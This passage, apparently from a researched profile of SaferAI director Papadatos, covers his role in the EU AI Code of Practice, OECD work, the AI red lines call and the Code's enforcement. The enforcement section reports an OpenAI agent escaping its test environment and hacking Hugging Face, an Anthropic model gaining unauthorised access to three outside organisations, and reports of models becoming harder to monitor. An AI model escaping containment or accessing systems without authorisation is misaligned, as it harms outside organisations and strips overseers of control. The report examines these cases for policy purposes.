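In the profile copied by Stackforce, Papadatos says he belonged to one of the Code's expert working groups, which dealt with how to classify and assess risks. This was probably Working Group 2, chaired by Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna. A disclosure under Papadatos's AI Frontiers article, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), confirms only that he gave feedback in a public process with more than 1,400 participants.

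Samwald, two other chairs and six vice-chairs drafted the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then approved the Code, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Papadatos could therefore comment on the text but not decide its content.

The Code has much in common with the framework that Papadatos and his colleagues published in February 2025. Under both, companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and work out how a model could lead to harm. This is weak evidence of influence, because both draw on established risk management and the drafters published a first version of the Code in November 2024, before the framework appeared, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Campos said that the Code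 had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework.

Papadatos also says he took part in the OECD task force that drafted the Hiroshima reporting framework. The framework is a questionnaire in which AI developers describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. It makes their practices easier to compare but doesn't oblige them to improve. The OECD confirms in its biography of Papadatos that he was involved in the Hiroshima Process, but doesn't mention the task force. The framework was still in use in 2026, when OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann described it at a summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

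His third role is in the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability, which he said he had "recently joined". The same passage gives his title as managing director, so he probably joined before November 2025. The OECD's biography of him doesn't mention this group either. Such groups advise the OECD, and its member governments decide what to adopt.

### Why Papadatos supported the Code

Papadatos's AI Frontiers article, published on 12 July 2025 within days of the final Code, is the fullest public statement of his policy views. He focused on the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models that may pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. At the time, these were models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which included every frontier model.

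A company that follows this chapter must write a framework, much like the safety frameworks SaferAI grades, and a model report showing how it applied the framework to a particular model. If a risk exceeds the limits the company has already set, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risk.

Papadatos thought the Code went beyond what companies were already doing in several ways:

- **Range of risks:** Companies must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. He wrote that no company's framework fully covered all four. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.
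- **Estimates of harm:** Companies must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words. Most had only compared a model's test scores with a capability threshold.
- **Limits set in advance:** Companies must define measurable levels of capability before they need to decide whether to release a model.
- **Outside checks:** Independent evaluators must test models, and companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports.
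- **Incident reports:** Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

The requirement for outside testing is looser than his account suggests. A company can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

Papadatos expected companies to adopt the Code because doing so would give them a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code was obeying the law. He overstated this benefit. Article 55 of the Act lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but they gain the formal presumption only by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write to support a law. Still, a company that follows the Code can answer a regulator's questions much more easily than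 one that has to justify its own method.

He also pointed to the EU's earlier code on disinformation, which he said companies had overwhelmingly felt compelled to adopt. This comparison is less convincing, because Twitter left that code in 2023. His suggestion that global companies might apply the new rules everywhere is more plausible, since following one procedure can be cheaper than following several.

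Papadatos acknowledged four weaknesses in the Code. It did not cover models that companies used only internally, although these could be an important source of loss-of-control risk. Companies could still choose how much risk to accept, and he wanted regulators eventually to set the limits, as they do in aviation. Enforcement would depend on the Commission's resources and political will. The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, might not deter companies that already spent far more than they earned.

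### Who signed, and what changed

Companies objected mainly that the rules were unclear and arrived too soon. Papadatos mentioned a letter in which 46 technology chief executives asked to pause the duties for general-purpose models for two years. Meta refused to sign the Code that July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Most of the other leading Western developers signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, saying that it supported the Code's principles of transparency, safety and accountability. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral's chief executive had signed the letter asking for a pause, so objecting to the timetable did not necessarily stop a company from joining. Papadatos was therefore broadly right that companies would have a reason to adopt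 the Code.

It is less clear that the Code made companies safer. SaferAI's scores for five leading companies hardly changed in the second half of 2025, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules, so it was perhaps too early to expect much. In 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four companies for weakening or dropping promises to pause development. All except Meta had signed the Code or belonged to a company that had. The Code lets companies choose their own limits, so a company could weaken such a promise without necessarily breaking the Code.

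In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depended on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to verify claims such as how much computing power a company had used and what its evaluations had found. This goes further than Papadatos's concern about companies choosing their own limits, since even a strict limit is of little use if a company can misreport whether its model has passed it.

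### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over new models on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission can impose fines, evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The power to restrict access partly answers Papadatos's worry about penalties, because a company with generous investors might pay a large fine fairly easily but would find it harder to absorb the loss of its European customers.

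His doubts about resources look more justified. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff days before enforcement began. That is a small team to check the work of several very large companies, even if it can hire outside experts.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be following its three chapters in another way. The Code seems to also influence companies that haven't signed it, which supports Papadatos's prediction better than the list of signatories does.

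Two incidents that summer exposed the gap he had described around internal models. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Drawing on a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

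Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Some argue that its research exemption applies to models in testing. If they are right, the Commission may have no power to penalise a company for failing to contain a model before release, even when the model harms outsiders. Papadatos had identified this weakness a year earlier, though he had written about models that companies used for their own research and development rather than escapes during testing.

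In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The signatories of the open letter wanted the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The known cases had not moved beyond information gathering, so the penalties' deterrent effect was still untested.

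### The Paris summit and the red lines

According to Papadatos's profile, a TIME opinion piece "featured" his advocacy for international AI safety standards before the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. It is unclear from this wording whether he wrote the piece, signed it with others or was only quoted in it. His AI Frontiers article is therefore a more reliable source for his views on international rules. In it, he argued that other governments should use the Code as a starting point and fix its weaknesses.

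The summit did little to advance common standards. Sixty participants signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Torchio, 2025, *The Paris Summit*). The columnist Parmy Olson called the agreement vague and wrote that it did almost nothing to make AI safer.

Papadatos's colleagues Campos and Chloé Touzet were similarly critical in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute. They noted that the organisers had scheduled no follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The omission was a practical failure as well as a symbolic one, because the summit was an obvious occasion to ask the companies without a framework why they had none.

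Seven months later, Papadatos was among the initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. It left governments to choose the limits, but its organisers suggested some, such as a ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons. Samwald and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed.

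A red line rules out a particular use or behaviour altogether, while the risk tolerances in SaferAI's research allow some chance of harm. Papadatos can consistently support both, because a government could ban the most dangerous uses and set numerical limits for the rest. Enforcing a ban on a behaviour would still require some way to judge whether a model is likely to show it.

Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. According to Uuk, the EU was only renewing its push for a global agreement in late November 2026, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would make one easier. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said this would take time.

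### Standards work and current duties

SaferAI also helps write technical standards, largely through the work of James Gealy and his colleagues. According to his OECD biography, Gealy worked in the American and European space industries for fifteen years, where he trained satellite operators and helped test spacecraft that resupplied the International Space Station.

The AI Standards Hub lists Gealy as co-leader of the project to write EN 18228, a European standard on AI risk management that CEN and CENELEC, two linked standards bodies, are developing. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international technical specification on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models.

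The European standard is meant for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it wouldn't replace the Code for developers of frontier models. The international specification is closer to the rest of SaferAI's research, since risk estimates like those in its cyberattack study depend on reliable test results. Papadatos now directs SaferAI, but there is no sign that he leads either project.

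The event notice from BlueDot Impact gives some idea of what his job involves. Papadatos was to give an overview of SaferAI's work and its theory of change, meaning how the organisation expects its work to reduce risk, while research scientist Jakub Kryś was to explain the risk models. The notice also describes policy work with the EU, the OECD, the G7 and "middle powers", countries with some international influence that are not superpowers. Papadatos still contributes to research, including the 2026 paper on open problems, but his role at this event was mainly to speak for the organisation.
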